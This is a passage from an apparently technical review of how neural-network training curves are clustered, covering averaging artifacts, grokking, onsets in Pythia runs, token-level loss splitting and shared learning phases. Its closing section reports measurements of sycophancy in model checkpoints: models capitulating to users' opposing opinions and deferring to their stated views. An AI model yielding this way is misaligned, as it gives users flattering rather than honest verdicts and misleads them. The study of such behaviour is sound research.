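A trajectory group's curve is also an average, so it has the same problem. If a researcher asks for two groups, the model will probably assign the five early runs to one and the five late runs to the other. The early group's curve then rises by .2 at each of the first five checkpoints and stays level afterward, while the late group's curve stays level at first and rises by .2 at each of the last five. Both curves look gradual, even though all ten runs jumped.

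In the individual records, each run switches between passing and failing at most once. If each run's chance of passing rose by a tenth at every checkpoint, and the results were independent, a run would switch 3.3 times on average.

Psychologists have long known about this. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces the objection to the 1930s, and *Revisiting Hebb* repeats it for human memory of repeated lists. A common remedy is to align the curves at their onsets before averaging. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at a different moment. The ordinary average rose smoothly, but the jump reappeared when they aligned the learners at the block of trials where each one reached 83% correct and stayed above it. People learning to sort images by a rule also jumped, from an average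 of 56% correct before that block to 97% after it.

Aligning the ten runs in the same way makes them coincide, because they all contain the same step and differ only in when it happens. A researcher can therefore analyze the height and steepness of the rise separately from its timing.

Alignment can also exaggerate a jump or create one. Suppose someone guesses at random on blocks of six yes-or-no questions, and we align the record on the first block with at least five right answers. Every earlier block must have four or fewer, so the earlier blocks average 46% and the chosen block averages 86%. Requiring the high score to last removes most of this effect. Smith and Ell also simulated learners with known abilities to see how large a jump the procedure would report, and concluded that nearly all of the 41-point rise was real. Anyone aligning checkpoint curves should run the same check, using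 runs that improve gradually and have realistic noise.

### Random onsets in Pythia

The ten-run example resembles what Baherwani and colleagues saw in their 50 Pythia runs. When models began copying a repeated sequence varied with the seed, and some smaller models never learned to do it. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The test was a single prompt that listed the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. A run counted as having the ability if "9" was its most probable next token at the final checkpoint.

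Three other tests gave similar results: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence referred to.

Each test used only one prompt because different prompts for the same task had different onsets in the same run. Averaging over many prompts would have smoothed the jump, just as averaging over runs does.

Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint before the jump recovered most of the improvement. To choose the heads, the researchers copied each one's pattern on its own and kept those that most raised the probability of the right token. They excluded heads that simply shifted their attention toward the first token. On the repetition test, one useful head attended to the previous token and another to the place in the first list that the model needed to copy from, and the task required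 both.

So the rest of the earlier model could already use these patterns when given them. This suggests that much of the machinery was in place before the jump and that attention was the missing part. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used in the test, so the experiment can't show that those heads carry a general copying skill. Across pairs of copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the top heads overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% by chance. That is some evidence of a shared mechanism, but each prompt also seems to depend on heads of its own.

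The method Baherwani and colleagues used to find onsets works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it. They used binary search, which takes about eight tests per run, instead of testing all 154 checkpoints. They tested a checkpoint near the middle, moved earlier if the answer was right and later if it was wrong, and repeated this until the onset lay between two neighboring checkpoints. They took the midpoint as their estimate.

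Suppose a model gains the ability at step 20,000, loses it at 50,000 and regains it at 80,000. The model fails a test near step 71,000, so the search moves later and reports 80,000. If the model loses the ability for good, it fails the final test and is counted as never having learned it. Baherwani and colleagues say they verified the assumption empirically, but they don't describe how or say how many runs or checkpoints they checked.

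This matters because OLMo3-32B repeatedly lost and regained arithmetic, and two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters had sudden drops in accuracy. Testing every checkpoint of all 50 runs would take 7,700 tests per prompt, which needs little compute for models this small. The finding that onset depends on the seed would probably still hold, but some individual onsets might change.

### Two-peaked outcomes

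If some runs have made a jump and others haven't, their scores form two peaks. Zhao and colleagues found this in their addition and multiple-choice experiments, and in a test of English grammar. For the grammar test, they trained small models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

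When 90% of the other training sentences were chosen to favor the English rule, models with three layers clustered around 70% and seemed to apply neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they consistently applied the wrong rule. Even when all of those sentences favored the English rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

As in the multiple-choice experiment, the peaks remained when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak. But loss on the language models' training data had one smooth peak across 80 seeds.

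These results are about model size and data mix, not training time, so they are not trajectories. Two peaks in the scores at one checkpoint can also come from runs that all learn the behavior, but at different times. In the ten-run example, five runs score 1 and five score 0 at checkpoint 5, but all ten score 1 at checkpoint 10. A researcher would have to follow runs for longer to distinguish those that will never learn from those that haven't learned yet. The grammar result is stronger evidence of two kinds of outcome than the addition result, because the unsuccessful grammar runs had settled on a different rule, though they might still switch with more training.

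### How grokking works

Delayed generalization makes this problem worse, because training can appear complete long before the model generalizes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave small transformers part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. On one task, division modulo 97, training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely changed for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

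Most later work uses modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums and worked out how it computed the answer. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using sines and cosines, and combines two positions to get their sum. Its score for a candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms

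cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies. For a = 100, b = 50 and c = 37, the bracket equals 113, so every cosine completes a whole number of turns and equals 1. For a wrong c, the cosines partly cancel. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints with two progress measures, internal quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the network's output, so it falls as the general solution forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers.

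| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Much of the general solution forms during the 8,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, in which the test loss hardly changes. Weight decay, a part of the training rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, then favors this solution because it needs smaller weights than memorization does. Test accuracy rises sharply as the memorized answers fade and stop interfering.

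He, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the process a little differently in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. In their run, test loss fell sharply until about step 10,000, after which weight decay slowly pushed accuracy toward 100%. But their network adds the representations of the two inputs, so it gives the same output for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. They trained it on 75% of the sums modulo 23, which means that about 72% of the held-out sums also appeared in the training data with the inputs swapped. The network should get those right as soon as it has memorized the training set. A test set like this can make delayed generalization look more gradual than it is.

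### Hidden progress

Nanda and colleagues' run falls in a sudden group when clustered by test accuracy, but would fall in a gradual one if clustered by restricted loss. Both descriptions are reasonable, so researchers have to state which measure they clustered.

Progress measures have limited use for prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five key frequencies before they could calculate either of their progress measures, and they say they can't predict when the jump will come.

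A more general approach is to keep the network's internal features and train a new final layer on them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) did this in 20 runs of modular addition, fitting the new layer only to the training sums. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, training loss varied by less than 8% and training accuracy stayed at 100%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%. The new layer reached 90% on the held-out sums more than 3,000 updates before the original network did. The features were therefore good enough to generalize before the network's own final layer used them well.

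At a 90% threshold, then, a run's onset moves by over 3,000 updates depending on whether one tests the network or its features. The size of this gap may be specific to the setup, which used an unusual training rule whose fixed-length steps keep the weights moving even when the loss is flat.

The gradual build-up also occurs on tasks other than modular addition. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) also studied combining permutations and finding which few bits of an input determine the answer. It measured how separable the network's internal representations of different answers were. On held-out data, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement in separability came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and the type of network. On training data, the range was 20% to 80%.

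Chou and colleagues also examined an earlier report of grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The earlier study used initial weights more than four times larger than usual and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that the network's features got worse before test accuracy rose, and that accuracy ended at around 80%, whereas a much simpler method gets close to 98%. With ordinary training, the delay disappeared. The run's accuracy curve resembles the one for modular addition, so clustering accuracy curves alone could group the two together despite their very different histories.

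### Whether sudden and gradual are different kinds

The choice of time axis affects how sudden a jump looks. In the division task, held-out accuracy rose at some point between 100,000 and a million steps. That range takes up 90% of the plot on a linear axis, but only a sixth on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

Whether a run counts as grokking also depends on the cutoffs used. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires test accuracy to pass 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026), which compares training algorithms, dates grokking from the first of five consecutive tests with at least 99% accuracy, and reports the delay as a number. Requiring five tests in a row guards against a lucky score, and reporting the delay keeps information that a yes-or-no label would lose.

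Several experiments suggest that the delay before generalization varies on a continuous scale. Power and colleagues found that when they trained on 25% to 30% of the data for one task, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. With much more data, the training and test curves stayed close together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the sums because larger shares remove the characteristic delay. If researchers can shorten the delay gradually until it disappears, it is hard to draw a line between delayed and ordinary generalization.

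Baherwani and colleagues found a similar transition in training loss. They trained models to predict rows of colored cells, in which each cell depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row. With short rows, loss fell smoothly. As they lengthened the rows from 4 cells to 256, the loss curves developed a plateau followed by a sharp drop, although the rules were no more complicated. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention toward the relevant cells, the plateau almost disappeared at every length.

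A histogram of steepness could still show two groups only because the checkpoints are too far apart. If they are 1,000 steps apart, every rise that takes much less than 1,000 steps looks equally steep. These rises pile up at the top of the range and may look like a separate sudden group. If the spacing created the group, it should spread out when the researcher adds checkpoints around the jumps.

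Something other than steepness would be better evidence that sudden jumps are a distinct kind. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) propose that an ability counts as emergent only if several tasks improve sharply at the same time and the model learns, at that point, some structure in the data that explains the improvement. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and limits on which words could go together. Scores on narrower tasks turned upward when the models learned those rules.

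By this standard, a steep curve on one test isn't enough. Nanda and colleagues identified the structure behind their jump, but they studied only one task per network. Baherwani and colleagues studied several tasks and found attention patterns behind the jumps, but the abilities emerged at different times. The definition may be too strict for a skill that matters in only one task, but after clustering, a researcher can use it to check whether the behaviors in a "sudden" group share a mechanism or only a curve shape.

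Lubana and colleagues also point out that their models were rarely trained on the same example twice, so they had no memorized examples to generalize from. Much language-model pretraining also rarely repeats examples. A late jump in a language model may therefore have little in common with grokking, even if the two curves look the same.

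## What clustering of training curves has found

Nobody appears to have fitted a GBTM or a growth mixture model to the checkpoints of a language model. Published uses of these two methods concern people, such as the women whose hearing Chen and colleagues analyzed. But researchers have used other methods to group training curves for units ranging from single tokens to whole runs. In some studies the curves fell into distinct groups, while in others a single path described nearly all of them.

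### Runs that take different paths

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on several tasks, using 40 random seeds for each task. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as the mean, the variance and the L2 norm, which measures the weights' overall size. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigned each checkpoint to one of three to six states. Runs that followed the same path through the states formed a group.

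Training runs on modular addition, the task Nanda and colleagues used to analyze grokking, followed several paths. Every run started in the same state and reached low loss in the same later state, but some moved there directly while others passed through one or two intermediate states. The direct runs generalized soonest. Their L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations as they left the first state, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 in the slower runs. Hu and colleagues call an optional state associated with late generalization a detour.

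On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, all 40 runs of an image classifier followed one path. The researchers then made training less stable by removing batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. This produced two paths. Of the 40 runs, 29 took a fast path and reached the accuracy threshold after about 3,500 steps on average, while 12 took a slow path and needed about 7,300 (at least one run took both). Making training more stable reduced the number of paths. With layer normalization and smaller batches of data, models trained on modular addition followed only one path and generalized about 30 times faster.

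| Task | Paths | Dissimilarity of runs | R² for time to generalize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | Several | .496 | .977 |
| Modular addition, stabilized | One | .038 | .514 |
| Finding the three bits out of 40 that matter | Several | .183 | .961 |
| CIFAR-100 | One | .028 | .094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | Several | .806 | .905 |
| MNIST | One | .063 | .049 |

Dissimilarity is the average difference between two runs in how they divide their time among the states. R² is the share of variation in the time to generalize that these divisions explain. The high R² values are less impressive than they look, because the divisions come from complete runs, and a run that generalizes late will spend longer in the states before generalization. Hu and colleagues say that they aren't forecasting. The two lowest R² values are about what chance would give with 40 runs and a few states.

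The stabilized addition runs all took the same path, so they belong to one trajectory group, but they generalized at different times. The time they spent in each state explained half of that variation.

A fork is also weaker evidence than a group, because Hu and colleagues count a task as forked unless all its runs follow the same line, so one stray run in 40 would be enough. Even the slow branch in destabilized CIFAR-100 looks more like a long tail of late runs than a second typical outcome, since its times to reach the threshold had a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps, against 460 for the fast branch.

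The number of states depends on the method too. When the researchers ran k-means on the same statistics, BIC selected 16 clusters, the most they allowed, in five of the six set-ups. K-means ignores the order of the checkpoints, so it tends to split one gradual drift into many clusters.

Hu and colleagues also studied five public runs of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Two runs took one path through training and three took another, although their loss fell at about the same rate and their average weights ended up nearly the same. Five runs are far too few to establish two groups, but a difference that doesn't show in the loss would be worth knowing about.

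van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to the 50 Pythia runs, with five states for every size. All the runs followed a single line of states except the two runs at 410 million parameters with loss spikes. Those two entered the third state early and then never made the usual move to the fourth. At 160 million parameters, all ten runs left the first state at the same measured point, around step 2,000. Timing varied much more at 410 million parameters, even without the two outliers.

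For the 410-million-parameter runs, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy. With ten runs and five states, about 44% would be explained by chance, and two bad runs account for most of the variation. The 99% therefore mainly reflects the unusual paths of those two runs. More impressively, hidden Markov models fitted to runs of 31, 70 or 160 million parameters each picked out the same two runs. The model fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs, the smallest, did not work well.

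These results may not help a developer stop a bad run early enough to save much training. The two runs left the normal path long before their accuracy suffered, but when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the training.

### Splitting each token's loss

One difficulty with clustering tokens by loss is that a token's loss can fall for several reasons. To write the 8 in 247 + 138 = 385, a model has to add 4 and 3 and carry a 1 from 7 + 8. If it learns these two skills at different times, the loss curve for that 8 combines both, and clustering may miss one.

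Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate such skills by splitting each token's loss among directions in weight space. A model with nine million weights is a point in a space of nine million dimensions, and training moves the point. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), has five steps:

1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out the directions already on the list. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
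2. For each token, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these changes over training. The result is the token's projected loss, with one curve per direction.
4. Drop the directions along which the average projected loss rises, since these mostly reflect back-and-forth movement. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
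5. Cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, one direction at a time, and discard the tokens that it leaves unassigned.

The main part of the estimate in the second step is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

where x is the token, b is the direction and θₜ is the model's weights at checkpoint t. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. If the loss falls by 3 for every unit of movement, and the weights move by 0.02, that direction gets credit for a fall of 0.06. The full method adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference to the results.

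Because each direction gets its own clustering, one token can belong to several groups, which a GBTM doesn't allow. The 8 in the example could be in a group for the tens digit along one direction and a group for carrying along another.

The researchers trained a nine-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and followed its loss on 5,000 output digits, using 50 directions. Clustering the raw loss curves largely recovered each digit's position, since the model learned the positions at visibly different times, but it did not recover carrying. In the best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry. Sorting by position alone would do almost as well, because in random sums the tens digit receives a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5%.

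| Curves clustered | Carries in best cluster | Recall of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw loss | .514 | .771 | 0 |
| Loss changes credited to single weights | .792 | .772 | .019 |
| POLCA with random directions | .902 | .655 | .031 |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | .973 | .736 | .355 |

POLCA clearly found something that raw loss did not, but the comparison gave it more chances. The first column reports the best cluster from any direction, so POLCA had up to 50 clusterings in which to produce a good cluster, while raw loss had only one. The extra chances can't explain the whole gain, because the method that credits single weights also had about 50 and reached only .792. But random directions reached .902, so for finding carries, splitting the loss at all seems to matter more than choosing the directions well.

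Another weakness is that the clusters cover only some of the tokens. For a typical direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens before clustering, and HDBSCAN then left more unassigned. They calculated recall, the share of carries that landed in the best cluster, without the unassigned tokens, so .736 overstates how much of the skill the cluster captures. They also chose the HDBSCAN settings that worked best on this task, where they knew the right answer.

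The last column needs careful reading because it defines a curve's breakthrough as the point where the curve bends most sharply over a window of 100 steps. A cluster's breakthrough counts as hidden if this point came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had leveled off. Every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is slight, so the 36% shows that projected loss often changes late, but not that the changes are large or sudden. A fall along one direction also doesn't have to appear in the token's actual loss, because a rise along another can cancel it. The choice of directions does matter, since random ones gave only 3%.

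The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. Clustering the raw loss curves revealed only one simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens. With POLCA, one cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its projected loss moved in the opposite direction to that of a cluster of similar phrases in lists.

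Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A cluster got such a label if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its tokens, or 70% of the words at one of the three positions before them. Each cluster had four chances to qualify, and nouns are common, so some random sets of tokens might qualify too. Without a comparison to random sets, it is hard to judge how good 22 out of 26 is, and the individual clusters are more persuasive than the count.

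It would be hard to use POLCA on a large model. The estimate in the second step assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between checkpoints, so the weights must not move far from one checkpoint to the next. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured projected loss every 20 steps for arithmetic and every 200 for English, whereas Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Computing Hessian directions for a large model also takes a lot of compute. Random directions take little, and carrying could be detected fairly well with them, but nearly all the late changes could not.

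### Sorting tokens by their trends

An earlier study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), followed tokens in much larger models and sorted them by fixed rules. It used checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) after some point in training, such as the first 10%. A token had an upward or downward trend if the slope was statistically significant. It had stagnated if there was no trend and its perplexity began and ended within 5% of its average.

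Only about 60% of tokens fit any of these categories. Most of the rest had wavy curves, which the researchers set aside. A group model would be most useful for these tokens, because a fixed rule can find only shapes that someone thought of beforehand.

A token's category also depended on the model's size. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also stagnated in larger models, but many that had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. For tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity in larger models first rose and then fell. When Xia and colleagues plotted the curves against each model's overall perplexity instead of training compute, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped.

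A "rising" token and a "rising then falling" token may follow the same path, with one model stopping partway along it. If some runs get less far than others, a group model can put trajectories of the same kind in different groups.

Xia and colleagues saw no abrupt change during training in anything they examined. They picked six BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy jumps with model size, and found that accuracy on them fluctuated over training but broadly rose smoothly as perplexity fell. Olsson and colleagues did find an abrupt change early in training, but they measured something different.

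### Curves that repeat from run to run

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, collected far more detailed curves and decided not to group them. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and fitted a smooth curve to the loss over training for each of a million tokens that weren't in the training data.

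The curves were similar across runs. For a typical token, the curve from a second run was closer to its curve from the first run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. This is partly because hard tokens are hard in every run, but the peaks and dips also lined up. Each of the five runs had its own initial weights and data order, so the text in a particular batch can't explain a dip that appears in all of them. Chang and colleagues suggest that models can learn some things only after they have learned others.

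This is compatible with the Pythia runs agreeing only moderately on multiple-choice answers. An answer flips whenever two options with nearly equal probabilities change places, so two runs can have very similar curves and still give different answers. A grouping based on loss is therefore more likely to reappear in a second run than one based on right and wrong answers.

Repeatable curves don't have to come in groups, any more than fingerprints do. Chang and colleagues described each curve with five numbers:

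- its final level
- how much it fluctuates late in training
- when it gets halfway from chance to its best level
- how much it rises along the way, which they call forgettability
- how much it differs between runs

All five measures were positively correlated, so tokens that ended with high loss also tended to be learned later, less stably and with more forgetting. The best predictors were how common the token was and how often it followed the four tokens before it in the training data. These properties vary by degree, which suggests a continuous range from easy to hard tokens more than a few separate kinds.

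Some curves at the edges of that range had distinctive shapes. Of the million tokens, 269 were among both the 5% with the most forgetting and the 5% with the lowest final loss, compared with about 2,500 expected if forgetting and final loss were unrelated. Of these 269, 92% went through a sudden rise in loss and later recovered. So models do forget some tokens and relearn them well, but this is rare. A group model with a minimum group size of 1% would never separate these tokens into their own group, even if the pattern is real.

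The study also shows that clustering by onset alone would group some tokens that models never really learned with the easiest words. In one set of 122 very improbable tokens with early onsets, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. Their loss reached its lowest point near the start of training, so their onset, which is halfway to that point, also came early.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) follows an OPT model from step 100 to step 30,800 on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each type of grammatical contrast, it uses change-point analysis to find when the model's perplexities for good and bad sentences separate. Clustering could start from these onset times, provided it distinguished contrasts that never separate from those that separate early.

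### The same phases in different models

The strongest evidence for one common path comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but Michaelov et al. also trained two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. At each checkpoint, they recorded the log-probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in context.

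They then asked how far three simple quantities could explain those probabilities. One was the word's overall frequency. Another was its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text. The third was how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it. They fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint and tracked the coefficients, which went through three phases in every model:

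1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply from about zero, and the weight on similarity rises with it.
2. The weight on frequency falls while the weight on 5-gram probability rises.
3. The changes slow down and the weights begin to settle.

The timing of the phases varied in ways that were hard to explain. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. The final weights also varied, with smaller models relying more on frequency. The models therefore differed in how fast and how far they moved along the same path. Runs with different seeds were almost indistinguishable, apart from slight differences in the first ten steps and one odd checkpoint late in a GPT-2 run.

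The shared path may reflect the task more than the models, since any system that learns to predict text will probably pick up common words before common phrases. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability. That share later fell, most in the largest models, which by then were starting to do better than smaller ones on benchmarks. So the regression explains least in the phase when the abilities developers care about appear. It also averages over all the words, which could hide groups of words that develop differently. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so their later development is unknown.

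### Test questions and attention heads

Studies that sort test questions by their curves have so far compared models of different sizes instead of checkpoints. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) trains models of increasing size, records how each does on every question, and clusters questions whose scores change with size in similar ways. The algorithm keeps the variation within each cluster small, enforces a minimum cluster size and sets the number of clusters itself. The clusters are used to forecast performance, because one formula can't fit both easy and hard questions but a separate formula may fit each cluster. The clusters don't have to correspond to real kinds of questions for this purpose, as long as the questions in each are similar enough to extrapolate together.

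Wu and Lo likewise got their opposing curves by dividing a continuous difficulty ranking into levels. They saw the same pattern on six sets of questions when they used three levels instead of ten. That makes the pattern more robust, but if difficulty varies continuously, we would also expect the pattern to remain when the boundaries move.

The clearest discrete groups found so far are groups of model parts. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. They estimated each head's complexity by randomly nudging its weights, keeping them near their current values and holding the rest of the model fixed, and recording how much the loss rose on average. If many different settings of the head work equally well, the loss barely rises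 and the head counts as simple.

The heads' complexity curves looked alike at the start of training and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves with k-means, the clusters matched the types they had separately assigned to the heads based on what each head does in the trained model. Some heads attend to the previous token, and some to the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came after it. The remaining heads mostly memorize common sequences of tokens, including some with gaps.

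This is better support for the clusters than any measure of cluster quality, because the classification didn't use the curves. The training history also added information, since the researchers say they couldn't have confidently grouped the heads from their complexity at the end of training alone. Moffitt made a similar point about delinquents at 15.

This grouping still calls for caution because it covers only sixteen heads, and the last type collects those that don't fit the others. The researchers can't verify the complexity estimates in a transformer, and they trust the order of the estimates more than their values. The groups also depend on the text used for the measurement. The two induction heads ended with almost the same complexity on general text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code, and further tests suggested that it had partly specialized in code.

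### Where groups appeared

| Study | Cases | Groups or one path | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | 40 runs per set-up | Several paths in three set-ups, one in three | Changing the set-up added or removed forks |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 runs per size | One path and two outliers | Loss spikes and accuracy |
| *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* | 5,000 and 12,600 tokens | Groups, after splitting the loss | Known skills in arithmetic only |
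| Xia and colleagues | Tokens in six model sizes | Three trends by rule, about 40% unsorted | Overlap between model sizes |
| Chang and colleagues | A million tokens | Not grouped | Five runs |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Models of three designs | One path | Different designs, data and sizes |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 attention heads | Groups | What the heads do |

One path with varying timing was usually enough to describe whole training runs. Several paths appeared when training was unstable, and Hu and colleagues could create or remove them by changing the set-up. A group of runs may therefore reflect only one way of training on a task, rather than the task itself.

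Clustering worked better on the parts of a problem, such as attention heads or the digits of a sum. Those parts were already of different kinds, and researchers knew enough about the kinds to check the clusters against them. Researchers have no comparable check for behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal. If clustering put these behaviors in one group, a researcher would have to find out separately whether they have anything in common besides similar training curves.

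None of these studies compared its groups with a single curve, shifted and stretched to fit each case, as in the SITAR model. This is a serious gap because two of the larger studies report nearly that pattern. The OPT models followed similar curves at different speeds, and Michaelov and colleagues saw the same phases begin at different times.

The test would not require new training. A researcher could follow the same few thousand tokens in all ten PolyPythias runs of one size and fit a growth mixture model and a shared-curve model to five of the runs. They could then check which model better predicts the other five, and whether the same tokens still cluster together.

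## Alignment-relevant behaviors and declines after fine-tuning

Sycophancy has the most detailed published history of the alignment-relevant behaviors, those that bear on whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Even so, the shape of its curve depends on which form of yielding researchers measure, and fine-tuning often changes how a model handles the test as well as how it behaves.

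### Two forms of yielding

Huang and Cai distinguish capitulation, which is giving up an earlier verdict, from deference, which is moving toward whatever the user says. Of their 741 checkpoints, 504 come from pretraining. They run every story with both possible first verdicts planted, "wrong" (W) and "acceptable" (A). Let P(r, u) be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" when the planted verdict is r and the user argues for u. Deference is

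δ = ¼[P(W, W) + P(A, W) − P(W, A) − P(A, A)],

which is half the average change in that probability when the user switches sides, so it can't exceed .5.

Capitulation, the main sycophancy score, measures how much more likely a model is to flip after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. A flip is a second verdict that differs from the planted one. A model that always flipped after an opinion, whether supportive or opposing, but never after a neutral remark would have the maximum capitulation score of 1 and no deference.

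OLMo-3 7B's capitulation score jumped from .24 to .59 over 2,000 steps at the start of mid-training. The score is the rate at which opposing opinions changed the model's verdict minus the rate at which neutral remarks did. Opposing opinions changed the verdict about 70% of the time before the jump and 91% after it, while neutral remarks changed it 46% of the time before and about 32% after. Around 40% of the rise therefore came from the model keeping its verdict more often after neutral remarks.

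Over the same checkpoints, deference doubled from .21 to .43 along with capitulation. Capitulation to bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" did not rise until the next 2,000 steps, when it went from −.03 to .17. Deference to an opinion in the user's first message stayed at about .33. These four curves could easily fall into three trajectory groups, although they all describe sycophancy in one run.

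Huang and Cai also observed the jump in only one format, which marks the turns with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels that base models can follow. The early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the released model's own chat format, so it is unknown whether the jump occurs there too.

### Three kinds of development or one

OLMo-3 7B's sycophancy jumped when its developers added data with instructions. Perhaps every lineage becomes sycophantic when developers add such data. If so, the different curves of OLMo-3 7B, K2-Horizon 3.7B and Apertus v1 8B would show the same development at different times, depending on when each model's developers added the data.

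Apertus only partly fits this idea. Its capitulation score rose from .10 to .27 at supervised fine-tuning and ended at .30. But its pretraining data already contained instruction-style text, yet the score showed no lasting trend during pretraining. The idea could still hold if the concentration of such text matters more than its presence.

The rise in Apertus is also not very distinct, because the fine-tuned model barely exceeded the highest of its pretraining scores, which ranged from .08 to .26. OLMo-3 7B scored almost as high before its jump as Apertus did after its rise. With an onset threshold of .4, OLMo-3 7B becomes sycophantic in mid-training and Apertus never does, while lowering the threshold to .25 moves the onset in Apertus back into pretraining.

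In K2-Horizon 3.7B, any rise happened before the first measured checkpoint, so its onset is left-censored. The curve may be flat because measurement began after a jump like the one in OLMo-3 7B.

Huang and Cai say they can locate changes but not isolate their causes. A direct test would be to resume training OLMo-3 7B twice from the end of its first pretraining stage, once with the full mid-training data and once without the instruction data. A third run could add the instruction data much earlier. If the jump tracked the instruction data in all three runs, "jumps in mid-training" would describe the data schedule rather than a kind of development. That outcome seems more likely, though Apertus is hard to reconcile with it.

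### Which questions a model yields on

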